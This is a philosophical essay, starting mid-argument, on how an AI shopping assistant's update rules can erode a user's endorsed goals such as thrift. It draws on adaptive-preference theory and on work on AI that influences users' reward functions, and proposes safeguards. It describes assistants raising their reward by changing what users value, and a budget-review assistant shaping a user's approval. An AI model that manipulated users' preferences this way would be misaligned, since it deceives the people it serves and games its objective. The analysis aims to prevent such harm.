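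- The outsider may treat a choice from a bad set of options as what the person wants all things considered.
- The outsider may miss a trade-off. A woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV may care about her health, but also depend on him for money and physical safety.
- The outsider may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

Khader admits that deliberation is harder when someone really doesn't prefer to flourish. She also accepts that some of these choices are rational and that an intervention should then change only the conditions, so the reviewer finds it unclear why the underlying preferences should be called adaptive at all. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports her general approach but argues that development workers need to distinguish between several states that the literature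 calls adaptive preferences.

### In defence of the fox

Elster opens the "Sour grapes" chapter of his 1983 book by quoting La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends by asking whether the fox did better to dismiss the grapes than to complain. The philosopher Donald Bruckner would often answer yes, since he argues that many preferences that other philosophers reject as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

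Bruckner starts from the idea that a preference ordinarily gives a person some reason to act on it, though other considerations can defeat that reason. Past choices and circumstances shape practically all preferences, so if limited options disqualified a preference, hardly any would qualify. Someone who becomes a teacher because they couldn't afford medical school, and who grows to love teaching, has as good a reason to teach as anyone. Bruckner therefore distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. If the teacher thinks about how they came to love the job and still endorses that preference, they can rationally act on it.

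Critics of this view worry about people who aim very low to avoid frustration. A gifted person who does this may be perfectly content and still have wasted their talents. Bruckner resists the idea that talent determines which desires are worthy, and the critic does have to rely on a standard the person doesn't share.

A more serious problem is that reflection can adapt too. In the early years of her marriage, Vasanti might have thought carefully about her resignation and endorsed it. Bruckner accepts that some reflection is inadequate, but thinks requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. He leaves open what standard between the two would be suitable.

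Dale Dorsey, another philosopher, doubts that the category of adaptive preferences is useful. He takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, adaptation can't be the reason. One person might stop caring about their health after years without a doctor, while another never cared. If this indifference is bad for the first person, it is presumably just as bad for the second, so a sound theory of what is good for people should explain both cases without mentioning adaptation.

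*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey that some but not all adaptive preferences involve a specific error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. For example, someone who wanted a challenging job to develop their skills, and didn't get one, might call their present job challenging because the commute is so long. "Challenging" then no longer describes what they valued. Adaptation can therefore help explain why a preference should be distrusted, at least when the person makes that error.

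Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, suggests another reply by distinguishing two ways a preference can be unreliable: as a guide to the person's own interests and as a guide to just policy. Begon thinks that all adaptive preferences lack autonomy but that only those that mislead about a person's interests are irrational. Dorsey's argument is strongest when the question is about interests. If we want to know how much the fox would benefit from the grapes, it hardly matters how he came to dislike them. But if the person who built the fence defends it by pointing out that the fox doesn't like grapes, it matters a great deal that the fence caused the dislike.

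### Three versions of Ana

Here are three ways in which Ana's first year with the assistant could end:

- She has had no thrifty suggestions since April, and in December she says that she never cared about saving. She would say the same on a quiet Sunday with her spending in front of her.
- She goes through her finances, thinks about how she wants to live and decides to spend more.
- She still endorses privacy, but the assistant has dropped it and now shares her location with any shop that asks.

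The last case involves no adaptive preference under any of these accounts, because Ana's preference hasn't changed. This is record drift, and it is wrong because the assistant misrepresents her and acts against what she endorses. Someone should correct the profile, which doesn't require a theory of autonomy.

The accounts also largely agree about the version of Ana who decides to spend more. Elster would see a deliberate change, Colburn would find no hidden influence if her reasons really explain the decision, and Bruckner would accept her own appraisal. Khader might still object if Ana were poor, because a preference for spending the rent money could meet all three of Khader's conditions however carefully Ana had thought about it.

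They disagree about the Ana who says she never cared. Part of what she says is false, because she cared in January and told the assistant so. Showing her that statement might be enough to make her reconsider. She could also be making the error about reasons described above. If she once took thrift to mean not wasting money and now takes it to mean cutting out coupons, she can sincerely say she never cared about it. But suppose she sees the old statement, understands it and says that she must have cared then but doesn't now.

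Elster's test doesn't settle whether Ana's indifference is adaptive. He argues that if people want to do something and know they are free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the want. Ana was free to use the discount supermarket round the corner all year, which suggests that her indifference isn't adaptive. She passes the test if she always knew about the supermarket, but she may not if she had come to rely on the assistant to tell her what was available.

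It is also unclear whether the drive Elster describes would operate in Ana's case. The fox can see the grapes, but Ana doesn't see the suggestions that the assistant leaves out, so she may feel no frustration about them. She could have lost interest in saving in at least two ways. She might have felt bad about her bank balance every month until she persuaded herself that money didn't matter, which resembles the fox's response. Or her concern might have faded because the subject stopped coming up. Elster's account fits the first explanation much better than the second, but the second seems at least as likely with an assistant that handles the shopping quietly.

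Elster also offers a more formal test, though only tentatively. Let $P_1$ stand for what a person strictly prefers when one set of options is available, and $P_2$ for what they strictly prefer when the options are different. Autonomous preferences should never include a pair $x$ and $y$ such that

$$x \mathrel{P_1} y \quad \text{and} \quad y \mathrel{P_2} x$$

One test for an adaptive preference is whether a person's preference between two things reverses when the available options change. When the fox gives up on the grapes, he may become indifferent between raspberries and strawberries, but he shouldn't start preferring the one he used to like less. In January, when Ana saw both cheap and fast suggestions, she preferred a week of cheap shopping with money left over to a week of fast deliveries. In December, when she sees only fast ones, she prefers the week of fast deliveries, so she fails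 the test. She would also fail if she had changed her mind by thinking it over while the cheap suggestions were disappearing, so the test can raise suspicion about an honest decision.

Colburn's main question is whether Ana's indifference depends on her not knowing what caused it. Suppose someone shows her that the assistant stopped suggesting cheap options in April because she had turned down so many. If this process couldn't have made her indifferent had she known about it, the influence was covert and her preference is less autonomous. If she could have become indifferent even while knowing about it, she was merely ignorant of the cause, like the person who loves dumplings. Her reaction in December is useful evidence but not conclusive, because she might stay indifferent for good reasons she had all along or for reasons she has since invented.

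If Ana has a comfortable income, her indifference to overpaying for groceries probably isn't adaptive in Khader's sense, whatever the assistant did to produce it, because overpaying is compatible with basic flourishing. Her indifference could count as adaptive if the extra cost means she can't heat her flat. Khader's account is therefore good at identifying the users who most need help, but poor at identifying a wrong done to someone who can afford it. An assistant could wear away half of a rich person's endorsed goals without producing any preference that meets Khader's definition.

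Bruckner would probably accept Ana's indifference if she still endorsed it after proper reflection, but it is hard to say what counts as proper. A year earlier, she would have known roughly what dinner costs at different shops. If she no longer knows, she might endorse her indifference only because she doesn't realise it costs her $200 a month. An assistant could at least give her that figure without collecting every fact about her alternatives.

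Dorsey would ask whether caring about saving is good for Ana, and would think her history with the assistant is irrelevant. That may be right about her interests. But suppose the company that makes the assistant defends its rule by pointing out that customers like Ana don't care about prices. The company is then like the person who built the fence, and it can't rely on her indifference without considering what caused it.

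### Options that thin out through a person's own choices

In the classic cases, poverty or oppression removes the options. Vasanti depended on her husband, and people living under a severe regime can't simply choose another government. Ana's options narrowed because she kept ordering from the fast shop, and she could have opened another app at any time. A critic may therefore say that she did this to herself and has nothing to complain about.

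The critic is right that nobody treated Ana the way Vasanti's husband treated Vasanti. If Ana is comfortably off, her case involves nothing like the same injustice or harm, and she can leave more easily. There is also less reason to override her new preference. An institution has much stronger grounds for trying to revive a wish for safety in women who have given up on it than a company has for trying to revive a comfortable customer's interest in discounts.

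But people can adapt to limits they imposed on themselves. Elster gives the example of couples who marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. They choose this restriction because they want to stay together, but he warns that they may end up wanting to stay together only because it is hard to leave. If so, having caused a restriction doesn't protect people from adapting to it.

Ana didn't restrict her options on purpose. She accepted a series of dinners, and somebody else wrote the rule that turned those acceptances into next month's suggestions. In the earlier model, after a year of the same acceptance rates, thrift had almost no weight under the compounding rule and 25% under the corrected one. Two women who responded identically to suggestions could therefore have very different options by December and, if their values followed their options, different values. Ana is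 responsible for accepting the dinners, but she can't be solely responsible for a result that depends so heavily on a rule she never saw.

The maker's motive also matters. Elster distinguishes adaptation from manipulation, in which someone deliberately shapes another person's wants. In his view, rulers benefit when their subjects learn to be content with little, but that benefit doesn't explain the contentment. The subjects adapt because constant frustration would be unbearable. Similarly, a company might earn more because its customers have stopped comparing prices, even if it never planned this. But if the company chose the rule because it expected customers to stop comparing prices, it would be manipulating them. Elster thinks we can condemn manipulation out of hand, and Ana's own part in the process would do little to excuse the company.

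So the difference weakens the claim that Ana has suffered an injustice, and it gives outsiders less reason to try to change her mind. It does much less to weaken the complaint that a hidden process influenced what she values. In one respect she is worse off than many people in the classic cases, because someone who can't afford a doctor usually knows that doctors exist, while Ana may not know which offers she isn't seeing. The difference also matters less for users with less money and fewer alternatives. For a housebound person on a low income who does all their shopping through one assistant, losing the cheap options could be a real deprivation, even if their own late-night orders started the process.

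## How can erosion of a value be told from an honest change of mind?

People outgrow goals. Ana may have learned thrift as a student with an overdraft. Ten years later, with a salary and some savings, she may decide that comparing the price of rice isn't worth her time. If her assistant still gave thrift its original weight, its record of her goals would be as wrong as one that had drifted.

So to protect Ana's values, an assistant has to distinguish an honest change of mind from *erosion*, not just keep every value from fading. In an honest change of mind, Ana gives up a goal for reasons she has considered or would accept if she considered them. In erosion, a goal she endorsed weakens even though she has encountered no good reason to give it up, perhaps because the subject stopped coming up. In either case, she may sincerely say that she no longer cares about saving.

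### Wanting to want

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, bases an account of the will on second-order desires, such as wanting to want to save money. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving, to understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. The important kind of second-order desire is a *second-order volition*, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

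Frankfurt describes three addicts who all take the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it. The willing addict is delighted with it and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Three customers who always accept the fast shop could differ in the same ways and still have identical logs. An assistant that learns only from acceptances treats all three as wantons, because it follows whichever desire is strongest and never asks which one the person wants to act on.

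This suggests that Ana has changed her mind if she no longer wants thrift to influence her choices, but not if she still wants it to, even if she rarely acts on it.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order volition is just one more desire. Suppose Ana's wish for a takeaway conflicts with her wish to save. If she also wishes to be moved by the wish to save, that adds another desire to the conflict, but doesn't explain why that desire represents what Ana herself wants. She could be a wanton about her second-order volitions too, not caring which of them prevails. Third-order and fourth-order desires would raise the same problem. Frankfurt had already replied that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire, so that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson thinks this is arbitrary, since it only means that the person refuses to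 go on to higher orders.

Frankfurt later conceded that his idea of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he then appealed to a person's satisfaction with their motives, meaning the absence of "restlessness or resistance". That may stop the regress, but it is a poor way to detect erosion, because Ana would feel no restlessness whether thrift faded because nobody mentioned it or she honestly changed her mind.

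Watson's own proposal is closer to the definition of an endorsed goal. He says people's values are the principles and ends that, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", they would say define a good life. He adds that some attitudes come only from upbringing. For example, a person can still feel that divorce is wicked after they stop seeing any reason to stay married. Some of Ana's thrift may be like that, and if she has lost only her guilt about buying coffee, she hasn't lost a value. Watson also partly agrees with the sceptic, because he thinks a value must have some influence on action. If Ana never felt any pull towards saving, even when it was easy, her claim to value it would fail.

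Another objection, which applies to Watson as well as Frankfurt, is that someone can shape a person's higher-order attitudes along with their other attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) gives the extreme case, in which a brainwasher makes a person endorse a motive. For a milder case, suppose the assistant writes Ana a monthly budget review that always mentions the hours she saved and never what they cost. By December she wants the fast shop, approves of wanting it, and says so in a cool moment.

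Some philosophers therefore add a historical condition, that the person must have come to endorse the motive through reasoning that nobody subverted. According to the same encyclopedia entry, it is hard to say which influences subvert reasoning without already relying on an idea of self-government. Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, treats the structural and historical approaches as two replies to the regress and finds problems with both.

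Frankfurt thought a desire could be a person's own even if somebody else had planted it. If someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, Frankfurt says, that person and the addict may both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same light may each be fully responsible for its going on. Similarly, Ana's new values may really be hers, and the assistant's maker may still be responsible for producing them.

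### Which Ana decides?

Ana in January and Ana in December could both be calm, informed and sincere, and still disagree. The philosopher L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* made a version of this problem famous. Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have known otherwise and also change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is having a child. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can't work out how much they would value that life, because they don't know what it is like, and becoming a parent may also change their values.

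Ana's loss of thrift differs from the cases Paul describes because she has ordered expensive dinners before and knows what they are like, and because she never faced a single moment of choice, as a prospective parent does. Her change of mind about privacy may be closer to Paul's cases. In January, she can't easily imagine living for years with an assistant that knows nearly everything about her, so her objection may rest partly on a bad guess about what that would be like. But her approval after several years may only show that she has got used to it.

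Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks whether people should decide by their current values, their past ones, their future ones or some mixture. His answer is to treat a person's successive selves as a group and combine their values:

$$U_{\text{group}}(o) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(o), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Here $U_i(o)$ is how much self $i$ values outcome $o$, and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight. The person chooses the option with the highest expected group value, using their present beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

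Suppose the assistant can show Ana a neutral list, with a fixed mix of shops, or a fast list, with only the fast shop. Thrifty Ana and spending Ana value a year of each as follows:

| | Neutral list | Fast list |
|---|---|---|
| Thrifty Ana | 6 | 3 |
| Spending Ana | 5 | 10 |

If thrifty Ana has weight $\alpha$ and spending Ana has weight $1 - \alpha$, the neutral list scores $5 + \alpha$ and the fast list scores $10 - 7\alpha$. The cheap shops stay on the screen only if thrifty Ana has more than 62.5% of the weight.

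In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew suggests how to weight the values of a person's past, present and future selves. He describes the current self as making decisions on behalf of them all until the next self takes over. It may favour its own values a little, but it should consider those of future selves, and perhaps those of past selves whose sacrifices it benefits from. If Ana lives in a flat that she could afford only because she saved for years, the values of her thrifty past self may deserve some weight.

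Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, admires the book but doubts that it gives much practical guidance. Pettigrew's character Fernando can irreversibly commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's formula doesn't settle what he should do, because it lets him give his selves at different times any weights that add up to one. Pettigrew also argues that selves who are psychologically closer to the current one deserve more weight, which favours the charity. Burri introduces Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same argument, she should lock in the portraits. One could add a rule that morally better values get more weight, but a hard choice may involve any number of such considerations,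 and the theory doesn't specify how to find or balance them.

Judging by closeness to her current self would also lead Ana to favour thrift in January and spending in December, so she would reject the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards. The method can still help her with a decision she knows she is making, but it is much less useful for telling whether a change that has already happened was erosion.

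### When the assistant can change the standard

Reinforcement learning usually represents what a person wants as one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change, and let the AI change it. They define a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* as

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

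- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible *cognitive states*. Each $\theta$ covers everything about the person that affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the AI can take.
- $\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that the world moves to $s'$ and the person to $\theta'$ after action $a$.
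- $R_\theta$ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state $\theta$, so the same event can get different scores from different versions of the person.

The problem arises from the transition function, because $\theta'$ depends on $a$. An assistant can raise its score by better meeting Ana's standard or by changing it.

Take the values in the table above and let the assistant choose a list for each of two years. Ana starts out thrifty. A year of the fast list turns her into spending Ana for good, while a year of the neutral list leaves her as she is. The total for each plan depends on which Ana does the scoring:

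| Lists in years 1 and 2 | Each year scored by Ana as she is that year | Both years scored by Ana at the start | Both years scored by Ana at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, neutral | 6 + 6 = **12** | **12** | 12 |
| Neutral, fast | 6 + 3 = 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Fast, neutral | 3 + 5 = 8 | 9 | 15 |
| Fast, fast | 3 + 10 = **13** | 6 | **20** |

An assistant that maximises the year-by-year total accepts one bad year to make Ana easier to please. The case for changing her is even stronger if the outcomes are scored by her values at the end, but if they are scored by her values at the start, the assistant leaves her alone. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of situation *normatively ambiguous*, because no plan is best according to every version of the person.

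They compare eight objectives a designer might choose. They define influence relative to an *inaction policy*, under which the AI always does nothing. An AI influences a person if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have under inaction. Below, the neutral list counts as inaction.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Plan for Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
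| Real-time reward | Ana as she is each year | Fast, fast | Often rewards changing her |
| Final reward | Ana as she ends up | Fast, fast | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Ana as she began | Neutral, neutral | Can lock her in |
| Natural shifts reward | Ana as she would have become under inaction | Neutral, neutral | Can't aim at anything better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana each year, but only plans that leave her natural path unchanged are allowed | Neutral, neutral | Often allows almost nothing |
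| Myopic reward | Ana now, ignoring the future | Neutral, neutral | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One Ana chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Ana, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Neutral, neutral | Often allows almost nothing |

The neutral plan is best under most of these objectives, but Ana's case is easy. In another example from the paper, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves Derek's initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable. Natural shifts reward gives the same result. Ignoring changes in a person's values therefore doesn't remove the incentive to cause them.

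Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid this, but in most of the paper's examples, the best plan under either of them is to do nothing. A tutor or a therapy chatbot has to influence people to be useful, and ParetoUD would forbid a lesson if even one possible version of the student would rather have skipped it.

Changing how far ahead the AI looks doesn't solve the problem either. Over one year, real-time reward favours the neutral list by 6 to 3. Over ten, it favours the fast list by 93 to 60. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases like Ana's, with two cognitive states and a change the person can't reverse. If the changed person can reach a higher average reward than the unchanged one, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. But a short horizon rewards clickbait, because it counts the immediate click and leaves out the later loss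 of the user's trust.

Ana's result also depends on comparing numbers from what are, in effect, two different people. If spending Ana gave the fast list 8 instead of 10, the year-by-year total for two fast years would be 11, and the assistant would leave Ana thrifty. We can't tell from her behaviour whether her 10 in December is on the same scale as her 6 in January. Choosing a baseline is also awkward, because every list of shops has some order and an assistant can't easily show nothing.

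The most important result for Ana comes from two stories with the same mathematical states, transitions and rewards. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them in future. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana, but any rule that uses only the mathematical structure has to treat them alike.

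Ana's numbers also fit two explanations. Her assistant could have worn away a sensible habit, or she could have grown up poor, never been able to spend money without shame, and slowly learned to relax. To tell erosion from an honest change of mind, we need to know something that isn't in the rewards, such as how the change happened or whether she wanted to change.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can only indirectly express a person's wishes about being influenced. They suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another, which would bring back something like Frankfurt's second-order desires. *What do you want to want?*, a thesis from Radboud University, describes a simulation of a simple version, in which a recommender received each user's goals for their own preferences. The users' preferences moved in the direction they had chosen,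 but the recommendations became less accurate, and both recommendations and preferences became much less varied. Such a system also has to rely on the goals it starts with, which are as open to outside influence as any other higher-order attitude.

### Would satisfying the right Ana be enough?

Even if a designer found the right Ana to listen to, we would still need to explain why satisfying her preferences is good for her. Researchers usually say that recommender systems estimate what people prefer and use the estimates to recommend things that are good for them. In effect, this justifies the systems by their contribution to welfare and measures welfare by preference satisfaction. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on old economic theories that behavioural scientists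 and philosophers have since undermined. They also doubt that recommenders have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

If they are right, a company can't show that Ana is better off by pointing out that she accepts more suggestions than she used to. In the two-year example, her yearly score rises from 6 to 10 without the assistant getting any better at serving the goals she started with. The company could claim more modestly that it helps people find things and leaves their welfare to them. That defence is reasonable for a search box, but harder to believe of an assistant that decides what Ana sees, places the order and learns from the result.

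Khosrowi and Beck's criticism makes it harder to treat the erosion of a value as harmless whenever the person ends up satisfied. The criticism doesn't imply that preferences are irrelevant to welfare, and Khosrowi and Beck call for better foundations rather than an end to recommenders.

### Four practical tests

Carroll and colleagues point out that people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. Rough tests may therefore be useful even if none defines an honest change of mind. Four tests seem practical enough to try on Ana's indifference to saving.

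**Would Ana accept the change if she knew how it came about?** This disclosure test is based on Colburn's question about hidden influence. If the explanation dismays Ana and she wants her old list back, that is good evidence of erosion. The test is easy to run and leaves the verdict to her. It fails in the case where Ana read a year of flattering budget reviews. She hears the whole explanation and approves, because the reviews also changed the standard she uses to judge the change.

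The test can also misclassify an honest change of mind as erosion. A man might give up meat after watching a film and later learn that the director staged the worst scene. He might be so angry that he disowns the change, although he has since found much better reasons for it.

**Would it have happened if exposure had stayed constant?** This question is close to Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence. A randomised experiment could estimate the answer by holding the mix of suggestions constant for one group. Suppose 30 in 100 ordinary users stop endorsing thrift, compared with 20 in 100 in the constant group. If the ordinary assistant didn't also keep anyone thrifty who would otherwise have changed, it caused 10 of the 30 losses. The experiment can't show whether Ana's loss was one of those 10.

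The constant-exposure test also counts influence as harm. Suppose the assistant suggests a few services that use Ana's location. She tries them, reads about the risks, thinks it over and decides she no longer minds sharing her location. If her exposure had stayed constant, she would never have tried them, so the test counts her honest change of mind as erosion, as it would anything she learned from a good teacher.

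**Does the change reverse when exposure returns?** This applies Elster's test for the farm worker to Ana. The assistant shows her the original mix of shops for three months. If she starts to care about prices again, her indifference probably depended on not seeing them. But the test can give the wrong result for a man who decides, after long thought, to give up gambling and asks his assistant to hide betting offers. If the offers come back and he bets again, the test treats his decision as a product of the filter, even though he made the decision first. Bringing the offers back may also have undone that decision.

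A lasting change doesn't prove that someone honestly changed their mind either. Ana's shopping habits could keep her indifferent after the cheap shops return, much as the accounts people had followed on X may have prolonged its algorithm's influence.

**Is it stable across moods and framings?** One test is to ask Ana on a tired Wednesday and a quiet Sunday, before and after payday, and about both "saving money" and "not wasting it". Watson notes that a strong desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts, so that they disagree with that judgement both before and afterwards. Repeated questions can reveal this and reduce the effect of wording, which worried Armstrong and Mindermann. But an honest change of mind can be unstable. Someone leaving a strict religion may waver for a year, certain one week and frightened the next, while someone who has never heard the case against the religion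 may give the same answer in every mood.

These tests tend to fail in the same cases. Suppose Ana has completely lost her thrift, along with the standards by which she might have noticed the loss. She doesn't mind when she hears how it happened, ignores the cheap shops when they return, and gives the same answer every day. She passes three of the tests, and the constant-exposure test can detect a problem only by comparing groups of users. Six months earlier, the explanation might have surprised her, a bargain might have tempted her, and her answers might have varied from day to day. The tests are therefore much more informative while a goal is still fading, so an assistant would have to start asking about thrift when its weight first falls, and keep some cheap options on the list until it has an answer.

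## Which update rules keep an endorsed goal alive?

An assistant that asked about thrift early and kept some cheap options on the list would be using a different update rule from the one in Ana's story. Researchers have developed several others, mostly for recommender systems, and nearly all of their tests use simulated users.

### Two records instead of one

The simplest repair is for the assistant to keep its weight for thrift separate from its notes on how Ana likes to pursue thrift. The weight changes only when Ana explicitly revises it, and her acceptances and refusals affect only the notes. If she turns down the cheap shop every Wednesday but often accepts it on Sundays, the assistant moves the suggestion to Sunday. It might also word the suggestion differently or propose a smaller step.

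Under this rule, refusals can't reduce thrift's weight, however many there are. But the weight will be out of date if Ana changes her mind and never mentions it, and the assistant can also start saving her less while the weight stays the same. Suppose she accepts 20% of suggestions to switch shops, which save $30 each, and 90% of suggestions to buy cheaper bin bags, which save 50 cents. An assistant that adjusts the size of its suggestions to get them accepted will end up suggesting bin bags, and save her an average of 45 cents per suggestion instead of $6. It should therefore choose between methods by how much they advance the goal, measured here by the acceptance rate times the saving.

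There seems to be no test of this exact rule. The closest is a recommender that Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, designed to keep two estimates for every item. *Enrichment* ($u$) is the value a person gets from the item, and *temptation* ($v$) is its pull at the moment of choosing. The user picks the option with the highest score

$$c\,u + (1-c)\,v$$

where $c$ is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The model assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something afterwards, so the system can separate the two by comparing ratings with choices. Users can also ignore the recommendations and do something else. Here are some invented numbers for Ana, with $c = 0.25$:

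| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeaway from another app | 3 | 8 | 6.75 |
| Weekly shop at the cheap supermarket | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Cheap frozen dinner | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the assistant suggests the supermarket, Ana opens the other app and gets 3. If it suggests the frozen dinner, she accepts and gets 7. So an assistant that only makes the worthiest suggestion can serve a goal badly. Extra suggestions can also do harm. A luxury takeaway with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 10 would score 7.75 and displace the frozen dinner.

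In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the new recommender beat others based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone and temptation alone. When the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching, even the click-based recommender did better than the ratings-based one, because it kept people away from something worse. Anwar and colleagues also used real film ratings, but they had to reconstruct the clicks, and the simulated viewers followed the same behavioural model that the recommender is built on. The new recommender infers enrichment from behaviour and ratings, so it lacks the main protection of separate records, where only Ana can change the weight.

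### A floor under exposure

Another rule reserves a minimum share of suggestions for each endorsed goal. Ana accepts 20% of thrifty suggestions and 60% of convenient ones, so if the assistant reserves a share $f$ for thrift and uses the rest for convenience, her overall acceptance rate is

$$0.2f + 0.6(1-f) = 0.6 - 0.4f$$

| Share reserved for thrift | Overall acceptance | Loss compared with convenience alone |
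|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 3% |
| 10% | 56% | 7% |
| 20% | 52% | 13% |
| 50% | 40% | 33% |

At five suggestions a day, a 20% floor means Ana accepts 219 fewer convenient suggestions a year and 73 more thrifty ones, a net loss of 146. If she accepted 40% of thrifty suggestions on Sundays and the assistant saved them for then, the floor would reduce her total acceptances by 7% instead of 13%.

The exposure floor breaks the feedback loop between exposure and acceptances. It also keeps the evidence usable by reducing the chance that a batch of 100 suggestions contains no accepted thrifty suggestion, from 82% at 1% exposure to under 2%.

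But a floor guarantees only that Ana sees cheap options, not that they are good. A company could meet the floor with shops that nobody likes, or put the cheap options at the bottom of the list. A floor may not preserve her habits either. If her acceptance rate for thrifty suggestions is 0.4 times their share, as in the earlier model where she gets used to what she sees, it will settle at 8% under a 20% floor. And if she has really given up on thrift, a fifth of her suggestions will be a nuisance until someone removes the floor. Nobody seems to have tested a floor for an endorsed goal with real users.

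### Goals as limits

An assistant can also treat a goal as a constraint, such as a monthly spending cap or a ban on sharing Ana's location. It then chooses the suggestions she is most likely to accept from those that respect the limit. Suppose a fast dinner costs $25, a cheap one costs $10, and Ana caps thirty dinners at $600. The assistant can order at most twenty fast dinners, however often she has refused the cheap ones. At least ten of the thirty dinners therefore serve her goal of thrift, even if the assistant otherwise always serves the goal with the greatest weight.

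Limits suit privacy better than floors, because it is unclear what it would mean to reserve a fifth of all suggestions for not sharing things.

Below the limit, however, the goal has no effect on what the assistant does. If Ana is on course to spend $500, the assistant has no reason to find her a bargain. Above it, the rule can be too rigid. A cap she chose in January doesn't allow for a week of looking after a sick parent, and a strict ban on sharing her location would stop the assistant from giving it even to an ambulance. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant must either overrule the person giving it instructions or let her drop the limit as soon as it applies.

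As a compromise, the assistant could let Ana lift the limit for one purchase, record this as an exception, and keep the limit in place until she revises it. If she lifts it every week, the assistant should ask whether she still wants it. No one seems to have tested whether such limits preserve endorsed goals over time. The assistant must also remember them, and the VitaBench agent that ignored a customer's minimum shop rating shows that it may not.

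### Asking before cutting

Low acceptance could also make the assistant less certain of thrift's weight without lowering it. Once the uncertainty is large enough, the assistant asks.

Suppose people who still endorse thrift accept 20% of thrifty suggestions, while people who have given it up accept 10%, since some cheap dinners are also good dinners. The assistant begins with a 10% probability that Ana has given it up. She then accepts 2 of the next 20 thrifty suggestions, which raises the probability to 19% by Bayes' rule. If dropping a goal she still holds and keeping one she has abandoned would each cost her 10 points, and a question costs 1.5, the expected costs are:

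| | Keep thrift | Drop thrift | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 20 suggestions | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| After them | 1.9 | 8.1 | 1.5 |

The refusals are reason enough to ask the user a question, but not nearly enough to justify cutting the goal's weight. However, if both groups accepted thrifty suggestions equally often, as Ana and Ben did with their identical logs, no number of refusals would trigger the question, so the assistant would have to ask occasionally regardless of refusals.

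*What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a vision paper with no experiment, distinguishes two reasons for being unsure about a user. The assistant may have too little data, in which case a question helps, or the person's choices may really vary, and then more questions won't produce a stable answer. If Ana sometimes wants speed and sometimes wants to save, for reasons the assistant can't observe, it should stop asking and either alternate or pick the option that is easiest to reverse. An and colleagues also suggest that users could set an "asking budget" and that the assistant could explain its evidence, for example by telling Ana that she accepted something on the last three workdays. She could then reply that this applies only when she is working late.

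In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed people 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. In some dialogues the user's preference was established, in others it had become uncertain, and in others the user had revised it. They then had eight language models write replies in a larger set of simulated conversations.

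| State of the preference | People's choices that favoured simply acting on it | Models' replies that mainly did so |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% |

When a preference was uncertain, people chose about equally often between replies that asked for more information, checked whether the preference still held, or offered options without committing to one. Given four candidate replies, two of them suitable, the models picked a suitable one 82.4% of the time in uncertain cases. But only 36.9% of the replies they wrote themselves used a suitable approach.

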